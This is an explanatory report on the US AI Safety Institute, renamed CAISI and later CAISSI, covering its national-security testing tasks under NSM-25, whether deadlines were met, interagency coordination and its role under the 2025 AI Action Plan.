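# The US AI Safety Institute's national-security tasks and its coordination with other agencies, 2024 to 2026

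## The institute, its three names and the documents that give it work

The US AI Safety Institute is a small US government office that tests advanced AI models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with hacking or with making biological weapons. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2024 President Biden gave it the lead in the government's unclassified safety testing of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The office changed its name in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026. This report calls it "the institute" up to June 2025 and "the center" from then on, since both later names begin with that word.

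The institute does its national-security work within NIST, a measurement laboratory whose scientists maintain the country's reference standards for things like time and mass, and whose staff write technical guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license a product, fine a company or order a recall. Firms follow its guidelines mostly because they find them useful or because a customer or another agency insists. The institute began with the same limits, and its staff can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to give them access.

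### Founding and names

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The first of its eight guiding principles is that AI must be safe and secure (Federal Register, 2023). In the order, Biden directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to write guidelines for AI developers, but he did not name an AI safety institute. The government announced one a few days later, in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

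President Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for a new action plan on AI and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. That review presumably covered Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which he had written to carry out one subsection of the revoked order, but the memorandum stayed in force for another sixteen months.

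| Name | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 to June 3, 2025 | Commerce Department, under President Biden |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 3, 2025 to autumn 2026 | Statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026, by October 12 at the latest | Follows President Trump's order of September 29, 2026 on the term "super intelligence" |

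The first name change has an exact date because Lutnick announced it in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He presented the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and dropped the word "safety" from its name. NIST says that Lutnick "re-established" the institute, which could mean that its mission changed as well as its name.

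The second name change came out of an order that changed the federal government's vocabulary. Trump signed the order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date but lists its last update as September 30, the day after the order. The center's third name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new acronym, CAISSI, keeps most of the old one, but the A and the I in the middle now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

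None of this changed what the center may legally test. Stanciuc reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. But anyone searching the record will find all three names in use. The heading of NIST's announcement of an interagency taskforce still has the 2024 name, although NIST updated the page in May 2026. The center's current home page has the 2026 name at the top and, further down, an assessment of a Chinese model under the 2025 name. Usage is also inconsistent in other departments. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extends the new term to official titles but leaves legal language and historical records alone. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal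 agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI".

### The documents that can assign work

A tasking is an instruction in a presidential or departmental document that assigns a named agency a specific job, often with a deadline. Its weight depends on who signed the document, whom that person can command, and the verbs in the instruction.

The best-known kind of document is the executive order. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes it as a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials to take or stop some action. It has a number, cites the president's authority and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials must comply as far as the law and their budgets allow. Any later president can cancel it with a signature, as happened to EO 14110. The other executive order that matters most for the center is EO 14409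 of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity that direct agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and work with private companies on AI security.

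Like an executive order, a national security memorandum comes from the president, and it binds the same officials just as firmly. The main differences are that the president addresses it to the departments and agencies concerned with national security, does not have to publish it in the Federal Register, and can classify all or part of it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually shortened to NSM-25, made the institute a national-security body. Biden sent it to more than twenty officials, including the Secretary of State and the director of the National Security Agency. It has a classified annex, so people outside the government cannot be sure they have seen every relevant instruction.

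The instructions in NSM-25 vary in strength. The National Security Agency "shall develop" a testing capability, while the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" one, so the department could comply by trying. The institute's own testing of unreleased models was "subject to private sector cooperation", so it would not have breached the memorandum if companies refused to let it test their models. Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the subject of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). From that day, any task Biden had assigned in NSM-25 remained an obligation only if another document required it.

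The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a weaker kind of document, because it makes recommendations that agencies can neglect without disobeying an order. In practice the difference is less clear. In its list of the center's news, NIST wrote that Trump had "tasked" the center through the plan to collaborate with leading American developers. Because the plan has the president's name on its cover, a small office has good reason to treat its recommendations as instructions.

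Next comes the statement or directive of a cabinet secretary. Lutnick heads the department that contains NIST, so he can rename the center and reset its priorities this way. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the center also renegotiated earlier partnerships with companies to bring them into line with directives from the Secretary of Commerce. A Commerce secretary can tell the center to coordinate with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, but he has no authority over those agencies and can't require them to respond. Biden had that authority as president and used it in NSM-25, which required every agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems to share the results with the institute, within the limits of secrecy rules.

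A statute, finally, is a law passed by Congress, and it outranks all of these. A president cannot repeal it, and it can bind private companies as well as officials. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, and is in the U.S. Code, contains the legal definition of AI and a section on NIST's work on AI standards. In his September 2026 order, Trump could change the word that agencies use, but changing the definition required Congress, so he gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legislative proposal.

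Executive orders, a national security memorandum, an action plan and a cabinet secretary have all given the institute work. The 2020 law gives NIST a legal basis for AI work in general, but it predates the institute and did not create it. The institute exists by executive decision, so it is easy to redirect, which is how it came to have three names in three years.

### Why there are two kinds of testing

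Under NSM-25, the institute led unclassified testing, and other agencies were to build up "complementary" classified testing in their own fields. Classified testing uses secret threat information or takes place on secure systems, and the government restricts its methods and results.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of why one office could not do everything. To score a model's answer to a question about bomb design, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which is likely to be restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Even the list of questions would reveal which steps weapon designers find hard. Biden therefore left nuclear risk out of the institute's remit altogether and gave it to the Energy Department, which already holds this information.

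Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are less clear-cut. Much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and public databases of software flaws, so a tester without a security clearance can learn a lot, for instance by checking whether a model can exploit a known flaw or correct a failed laboratory procedure. But that tester lacks intelligence about which pathogens a particular group is trying to obtain or which flaws a foreign service is already using. Classified chemical and biological evaluations could also be mistaken for the development of offensive weapons, so Biden told the officials planning them to consider safeguards against this.

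NIST may withhold an unclassified report on an unreleased model if it contains a company's trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Under NSM-25, the agency that wanted to use a model decided whether it should, and that decision was separate from safety testing.

The government probably made a civilian standards body the main contact for AI companies, even though other agencies held the threat information, because it needed the companies' cooperation. Biden noted in NSM-25 that the computing power and expertise behind modern AI are largely "concentrated in the private sector", and all the testing he set out was voluntary. The government therefore had to persuade companies to give it access to their most valuable product before release. NIST has worked with industry on standards for decades and cannot punish a company for what a test finds. The National Security Agency collects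 foreign intelligence, and a developer with customers abroad might well hesitate to be seen giving it an unreleased model. A single point of contact also spares a company from negotiating with half a dozen agencies in turn.

One fair objection to this design is that companies trust the center because it has no power over them, which leaves it unable to force their cooperation when it matters. Its testers may also spend their time on the wrong dangers if they lack access to intelligence. The design works only if agencies with classified information share what they can. The design remains in place, at least on paper. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and as the leader of "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may pose national-security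 risks.

### The agencies that recur

Most of the center's partners appear in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the November 2024 announcement of an interagency group on testing AI for national-security risks. The Pentagon also goes by two names, the Department of Defense on the center's page and the Department of War in recent White House documents.

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center is the unit that NSM-25 put in charge of classified tests of models' hacking ability.
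- The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, ten of which joined the taskforce at the start. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile and had the main role in testing models for nuclear and radiological risks.
- The Department of Homeland Security advises on chemical and biological threats. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services to defend themselves.
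- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes the military's own use of AI. The Pentagon announced a "super intelligence" name for it on November 13, 2026, according to a Russian state outlet, in Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026).
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, brings knowledge of biology.
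- The Department of State conducts foreign policy. Its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus negotiate and carry out agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and work to stop their spread.

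## The tasks set in October 2024 and whether they were met

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 contains nearly all the testing work that Biden gave the institute and its partner agencies. Most of the tasks have a deadline, counted in days from the signing on October 24, 2024. Biden left office on the 88th day, before any of the fixed deadlines in section 3.3, the earliest of which was the 120th day. The day after the signing, McKenzie (2024) noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall under the next administration.

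### The institute's role

Section 3.3(c) made the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, the "primary United States Government point of contact" for private AI developers, responsible for arranging voluntary tests of frontier models before and after public release. The institute could arrange tests without running any itself, by finding the right people at a company and bringing in an agency with the right expertise. Biden also told Commerce to build "an enduring capability" to lead voluntary unclassified testing for the whole government, but only of models that developers had not yet released.

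The tests had to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Biden did not define the last term, which usually means how much a model can do without a person directing it. Commerce could add other risks, and it was to look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate". The Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risk, even in unclassified tests.

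Although the institute's role was "primary", section 3.3(d) left every agency free to test models for its own purchases, including models not yet on the market. A company might therefore hear from the institute about a safety test and from the Pentagon about a contract trial for the same unreleased model. If any agency concluded that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, however, the government would normally tell the developer through the institute under section 3.3(e)(iv). Biden did not explain how the institute would pass on a classified finding.

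The institute was already doing part of this job. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each agreement set up a framework for giving the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. A senior Biden official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. That seems right, since the memorandum mostly gave presidential backing to an existing arrangement.

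The role also continued after the change of president. In March 2026, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides for an advisory committee, still listed coordinating the agencies and assessing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities among the center's activities. This evidence suggests that Commerce did what section 3.3(c) required, at least for the companies willing to take part.

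### The deadlines

In the table below, "partly done" means that public documents show only some of what Biden ordered, or show it only after the deadline. "Unknown" means that the agency could have finished the task without anyone outside the government knowing, or that the available evidence is inconclusive. A task would count as "done" if a public document showed all of it by the deadline, and "not done" if good evidence showed that the agency never did it. None of the tasks with deadlines clearly fits either description.

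| Task in section 3.3 | Owner | Deadline | Judgement | Evidence, or what would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share results of AI safety tests with the institute, (f)(i) | Every agency that runs or funds such tests | 30 days after each test | Unknown | A log of transfers, or an audit |
| Develop rapid classified testing for cyber threats, (f)(ii) | NSA's AI Security Center, with the institute | February 21, 2025 | Unknown | A dated classified test, even without its results |
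| Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks, (f)(iii) | Energy, mainly through NNSA | February 21, 2025 | Unknown | Energy accepted the role publicly; an account of working facilities would settle it |
| Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, (e)(i) | The institute | April 22, 2025 | Partly done, perhaps done | One certain test, of OpenAI's o1; one possible, of o3 |
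| Issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks, (e)(ii) | The institute | April 22, 2025 | Partly done | Second draft in January 2025, apparently no final version |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks or other methods, (e)(iii) | The institute | April 22, 2025 | Partly done, mostly late | Publications on method in 2026 |
| Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, (f)(iii)(A) | Energy | April 22, 2025 | Unknown | The name of a model and the date of its test |
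| Seek to convene researchers and publishers on standards for publishing biological and chemical models, (g)(iv) | National Science Foundation, with the institute and others | April 22, 2025 | Unknown | A record of the meeting, or the standards |
| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations, (g)(i)(A) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | May 22, 2025 | Unknown | The roadmap, or an official's confirmation |
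| Support the use of computing and AI for biosafety and biosecurity, (g)(ii) | Pentagon, Health and Human Services, Energy, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation and others | June 21, 2025 | Unknown | Tools or spending that an agency attributes to this clause |
| Report to the President on safety assessments, (e)(v) | The institute | July 21, 2025, then yearly | Unknown | The report, or an official's reference to it |
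| Report to the President on nuclear and radiological evaluations, (f)(iii)(B) | Energy | July 21, 2025, then yearly | Unknown | The report, or an official's reference to it |
| Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests, (g)(i)(C) | Energy | July 21, 2025 | Unknown | A budget line or a named laboratory |
| Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, (g)(v) | White House science, security and pandemic offices | April 17, 2026 | Unknown | The guidance |

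### What the institute produced

Section 3.3(e)(i) required the institute to "pursue" preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It clearly tested one, OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a test that the institute ran with its British counterpart. OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on December 5, 2024. The testers compared o1 with several other models, including a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released on October 22, so at least some of the work probably took place after Biden signed the memorandum.

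The institute tested that same Claude model before the memorandum was issued, which rules out the obvious candidate for the second test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on November 19, reports that the institute shared its findings with Anthropic before the model's release, which came two days before the memorandum. The institute therefore published results for two models within the 180 days but tested only one of them in that period.

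A better candidate is OpenAI's o3. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects AI companies' answers to the nonprofit's questions about safety, includes an answer evidently from OpenAI. The company wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with independent testers, and cited the o3 system card, a document developers publish at a model's release to describe its capabilities and risks. OpenAI (2025) dated that card April 16, six days before the deadline. But the company was describing its outside testers as a group, so a US test of o3 is likely but not proven.

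Biden also required the tests to assess whether a model could aid offensive hacking, speed up work on biological "and/or" chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The o1 test covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The lack of a chemical test is acceptable because "and/or" allowed the institute to test for either kind of weapon. For biology, the institute used multiple-choice questions about research tasks, which give some evidence of a model's usefulness in a laboratory but much less of its usefulness for weapons work. The institute did not test malicious autonomy separately, although the model worked as an agent in the hacking and software tasks, using software tools and choosing its own steps.

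Before release, the institute then had to share its findings and any appropriate mitigations with the developer, other agencies and the President's national security adviser. OpenAI received the findings, and other agencies saw at least some of the work, because experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed records of o1's attempts at the hacking tasks. It is unknown whether the adviser received anything. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) declined to judge whether the model was safe to release, and noted that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. The test was therefore one of capabilities, and the report does not include any advice the institute may have given OpenAI about mitigations.

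The guidance for developers got further than anything else the institute had to write. Under section 3.3(e)(ii) it had to cover five topics:

- measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons or automated hacking
- societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people
- measures to prevent misuse
- ways to test whether those measures work
- risk management from before development through to release

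The institute had already published a first draft in July 2024, under Biden's EO 14110. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), cites section 3.3(e)(ii) as part of its basis. The institute took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from EO 14110. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

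The draft has seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they have managed it. Developers are to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a model that repeats a poison recipe available in a library adds little risk. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute revised the text after comments from more than 70 experts and added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The appendices closely match the first of Biden's five topics.

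The institute's guidance matches the rest of Biden's request less closely. It covers sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, which is part of the second topic. The institute acknowledged that few techniques exist for testing whether safeguards work in real conditions. It also left out accidents, though Biden had asked for guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" in general. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the guidance as structured and pragmatic in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

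NIST published the second draft on January 15, 2025, and took comments until March 15. That left 38 days before the deadline, and no final version appears to have followed. Developers could still use the draft. But under section 3.3(g)(iii), Biden had also required federal agencies that release certain models trained largely on biological or chemical data to adopt the institute's guidance on those subjects "after the publication". If a draft doesn't count as publication, that duty never began.

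Biden asked the institute to "develop or recommend" benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that testers use to compare models, or "other methods" for assessing skill in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. Recommending existing benchmarks would have been enough. Before the deadline, the institute used public benchmarks in its own tests and wrote an appendix to the misuse guidance about how to measure risk. Neither amounts to a recommendation for assessing skill in mathematics, for example.

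The closest match to the task came much later, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft about how to run such tests consistently. NIST's *New Report* describes a related publication on the statistics of benchmark results. Both are about method, which the task's wording allowed. By March 2026 the center was also running automated evaluations of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, so it had evidently chosen or built some benchmarks for its own use.

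The report to the President is the hardest of the institute's own tasks to judge, because Biden did not require anyone to publish it. The institute had to summarise the findings of safety assessments it had done or received, say whether it had thought mitigations necessary and whether they worked, and assess the quality of the testing methods. A public version would answer many of the questions that the o1 evaluation leaves open. The report was to go to the President through the national security adviser, with copies to other agencies as appropriate, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that the center failed to write one.

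### The other agencies' share

Agencies had to share their test results with the institute within 30 days of finishing a test. Results from a test that ended on the day Biden signed were due by November 23, 2024. The rule also covered testing that an agency only paid for, so a university team's work on a federal grant could trigger it. The exception for classified and controlled information might have allowed an agency to send only a summary, or nothing. It is also unclear whether a trial that an agency ran before buying a model, which section 3.3(d) treats separately, counted as a safety test.

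The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid, classified testing of how far AI systems could speed up offensive cyber operations. Its experts helped test o1 well before the deadline, but that test was unclassified and used public hacking challenges, so it shows that the agency cooperated with the institute but not whether it developed classified testing.

The Energy Department had a longer list of tasks. Its nuclear and radiological testing was to include automated evaluations, a way for human experts to probe models directly, and the technical and legal means to move models quickly into secure facilities. It had to test models as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that might bring out hidden abilities. Each evaluation was due within 30 days of a model reaching NNSA at a suitable classification level, so the deadline never took effect if a company didn't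 hand over its model. Biden also expected the department to test open-weight models, which it could do without a company's cooperation because anyone can download them.

In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the signing, the Department of Energy accepted the lead on nuclear and radiological testing and described itself as coordinating the government's assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*, instead described Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats.

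The memorandum divides the work among three agencies. The institute was to lead the unclassified tests, the Department of Energy was to provide facilities for the classified ones, and the Department of Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret the results. All three had to write the roadmap for classified evaluations together, in consultation with the Pentagon. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) takes two pages to list the parts on biology alone. With responsibility shared this way, each agency could easily assume that another had the lead, and no single agency would have to answer for a missing roadmap.

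### Failure or lapse

Most of the gaps arose before Trump rescinded NSM-25 and cannot be explained by that decision. He rescinded it on June 5, 2026, seven weeks after the last first-time deadline in section 3.3, so the agencies were bound by it for all the time Biden gave them. The rescission did cancel the second round of annual reports, due in July 2026, which are the clearest case of a lapse.

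The change of president in January 2025 probably did more damage. The guidance for developers was five days into its comment period when Trump revoked EO 14110, which Biden had told the institute to build on. The institute had produced two drafts in about six months and had no obvious technical reason to stop. There is no public explanation of why it stopped, but the change of administration seems a more likely cause than a failure to do the work.

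The center did take up the benchmarks under Trump, while the memorandum still applied, but published its main work on them about a year after the deadline, a fairly minor failure. For the tasks marked "unknown", it is impossible to tell whether an agency finished on time, finished late or quietly dropped the task.

Missing a deadline also carried little penalty. Section 8 made the memorandum subject to available funding and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. An agency that fell behind had to answer to the White House, but by the time any of these tasks came due, a new president with his own plans for AI had taken office.

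### The Coordination Group

Section 6 contains the memorandum's machinery for keeping the agencies in step. Within 45 days, by December 8, 2024, a set of agencies had to form an AI National Security Coordination Group from their chief AI officers and suitable technical staff. Biden named eleven members:

- the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security
- the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending
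- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps

The chief AI officers of the Pentagon and the national intelligence director's office were to co-chair the group. Commerce had no guaranteed seat. Its chief AI officer could join as a full member only if Commerce belonged to the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for sensitive government computer systems. Even then, the head of the institute would not have had a seat.

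Leaving Commerce out made some sense, because the group dealt with the government's own use of AI. Its job was to harmonise how agencies develop, approve, buy, use and evaluate AI on national security systems, meaning the computer systems that handle things like intelligence, military command and weapons. Section 3.3(d) kept the institute out of those decisions. But the group's job included evaluation, and its members included every agency that was building classified tests "in coordination with" the institute. Leaving Commerce out meant that the institute, which had the closest contact with AI developers, had no guaranteed place in the group's discussions.

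Biden told agencies to work together on the safety tests, using phrases such as "in coordination with" and "in consultation with", but he did not create a standing committee for this. The institute and its partners filled that gap four weeks later by setting up their own taskforce.

Section 6 also required the heads of seven bodies to send the President a detailed account of what they had done about each of their tasks, including those in the classified annex. The first reports were due by July 21, 2025, with new ones every year for at least five years. The seven bodies were Commerce, State, the Pentagon, Energy, the national intelligence director's office, the US mission to the United Nations and the foreign aid agency USAID. The NSA had to contribute through the Pentagon and the intelligence director. Homeland Security was not on the list, even though it had a continuing part in the chemical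 and biological work. Commerce's report, if it exists, would settle most of the open questions about the institute. Like the institute's own report, these reports were for the President, and Biden didn't require the agencies to publish them.

The Coordination Group also had to set up a committee on hiring AI specialists by January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, and, by October 24, 2025, to report on making agencies' AI systems work together. Whether the group met either deadline, or ever convened, is unknown.

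### Praise, criticism and voluntary access

Parrish and colleagues reported a month after the signing that ITI, a technology trade association, praised the effort to give the institute a prominent role and expected it to bring companies and government together on the security of AI models. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies were being "left to police themselves". It was concerned about how the agencies would use AI and how little they would have to disclose. The concern about disclosure could also apply to the safety tests, since eleven of the fourteen tasks in the table are marked "unknown", partly because Biden asked mainly for reports to officials.

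Other early readers worried about whether the memorandum would last. Before the November election, CSIS pointed out that many of the deadlines would fall under a new president whoever won, and suggested that Trump might cancel only parts of the document. After the election, the law firm Covington said it was not yet clear whether he would rescind, replace or maintain it, and he eventually did all three.

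The institute's reliance on voluntary access to models drew little comment. Covington noted as a point of law that the two-model test depended on private sector cooperation, but did not object. The official who spoke to CSIS counted the voluntary agreements with companies among the institute's achievements.

A reasonable case for the voluntary approach is that the institute could start work without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and that two of the leading developers had already agreed to take part. But the institute could not compel any company to participate, and Biden asked for little. He set the minimum at two models when the institute had agreements with two companies, so it could meet its target without persuading anyone new. He also did not require it to report which companies had refused.

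## The 2025 redesign and the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on February 11 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The White House asked the public what its new action plan should contain and received nearly 9,000 comments. The law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) reports that some AI companies used their comments to ask the administration to keep the institute and its model testing. Others wanted it to become a "front door" to the government for companies with national-security questions. Lutnick's redesign of June 3, 2025 gave both groups much of what they had asked for.

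### Lutnick's statement

In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, Lutnick kept the center inside NIST and gave it six functions:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
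- assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone can trigger later
- coordinate with other agencies to develop evaluation methods and run evaluations
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards

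Lutnick named five partners for the coordinating work: the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the intelligence community and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He did not name the State Department. He also told the center to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls exports of advanced chips. Officials deciding which chips to keep from China presumably want to know how good Chinese models are.

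The center was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks". Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but did not define the phrase. It probably means harm that testers can show in an experiment, such as a model breaking into a computer, as opposed to predictions about a future model escaping human control. This distinction is hard to apply, because testers can observe a model acting on its own as easily as they can observe it hacking, and nobody can responsibly demonstrate that a model helps a person build a biological weapon.

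Lutnick also complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he said the center would keep commercial systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow, wrote the following day that this language was somewhat contradictory. The complaint is also odd because the office had no regulatory power.

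### The plan's seventeen recommendations

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* seven weeks later, on July 23, 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The third pillar includes testing frontier models for national-security risks, alongside export controls.

The center's name appears in seventeen recommended actions in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the plan. NIST also counted seventeen, which it called "taskings", in its December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. To reach that number, NIST must have counted one sentence twice, since it appears word for word under both frontier-model evaluation and biosecurity. The table below merges the two entries.

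| Subject | Verb | Lead | Partners or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security risks of frontier models | Evaluate | The center | Developers; agencies with expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| Flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy | Evaluate and assess | The center | National security agencies |
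| Chinese frontier models' alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship | Conduct research and, "as appropriate", publish | The center | None named |
| Meetings on how to build evaluations | Convene | The center | Federal agencies and researchers |
| National-security evaluations (also listed under biosecurity) | Build, maintain and update "as necessary" | None named | The center, national security agencies, research institutions |
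| Protection of American AI companies against hackers, insiders and other threats | Collaborate | Pentagon, Homeland Security, the center, intelligence agencies | Leading American developers |
| Technical standards for high-security data centers | Create | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST including the center | Industry and, as appropriate, federally funded research centers |
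| AI in the standards and equipment of incident-response teams | Partner | NIST, including the center | AI and cybersecurity industries |
| Guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI themselves | Publish | NIST, including the center | None named |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Prioritize, collect and distribute | None named | Intelligence agencies, Energy, the center, National Security Council, OSTP |
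| A hackathon in which academics test AI systems | Coordinate | None named | Pentagon, Energy, the center, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation, universities |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Launch | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | The center, National Science Foundation |
| A center for sharing information on AI security threats | Establish | Homeland Security | The center, Office of the National Cyber Director |
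| An intelligence community standard on AI assurance | Publish | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Pentagon, the center |
| CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents | Modify | None named | The center, as one of the offices to consult |
| Leading AI researchers | Prioritize recruitment | None named | NIST, the center, Energy, Pentagon, intelligence agencies |

None of these recommendations has a deadline, and the only timing for the center is that its meetings on evaluations should take place at least twice a year. Agencies and outside readers have nonetheless described the plan in stronger terms than the White House did. NIST said the plan "mandated" its reorganized industry consortium, though the plan only recommends convening it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wrote that the plan "directs" NIST to evaluate Chinese models.

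The center's strongest role is in testing frontier models. The White House justifies these tests partly by arguing that, because American developers are ahead, adversaries will probably soon have models with similar risks. Testing an American model before release therefore also gives early warning about foreign ones.

The plan treats the security of foreign systems and the politics of Chinese models as separate subjects. It mentions publication only for the political evaluations, so the center could keep its security findings inside the government, though it has published assessments of several Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, so the center mainly needs computers to run them on. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that NIST had asked in a public notice which companies could host and run such models for its evaluations. Such notices are used to survey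 the market and are not contracts.

The plan's biosecurity section gives the center one task, helping to build and update evaluations. The plan also lists this task elsewhere, and it names no lead for the work. Most of the section is about companies that make DNA to order. The White House wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

The AI Action Plan called for incident response teams to prepare for failures of AI systems as well as ordinary cyberattacks. CISA would revise its playbooks to have agencies' chief information security officers consult the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "as appropriate". A new threat-sharing center, led by Homeland Security, would let operators of critical infrastructure exchange warnings about attacks on AI. More than a year later, CAISI published a set of practices for handling incidents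 during the training and evaluation of models, according to NIST. The practices cover part of the recommendation, but they are aimed more at AI developers than at the response teams the plan describes.

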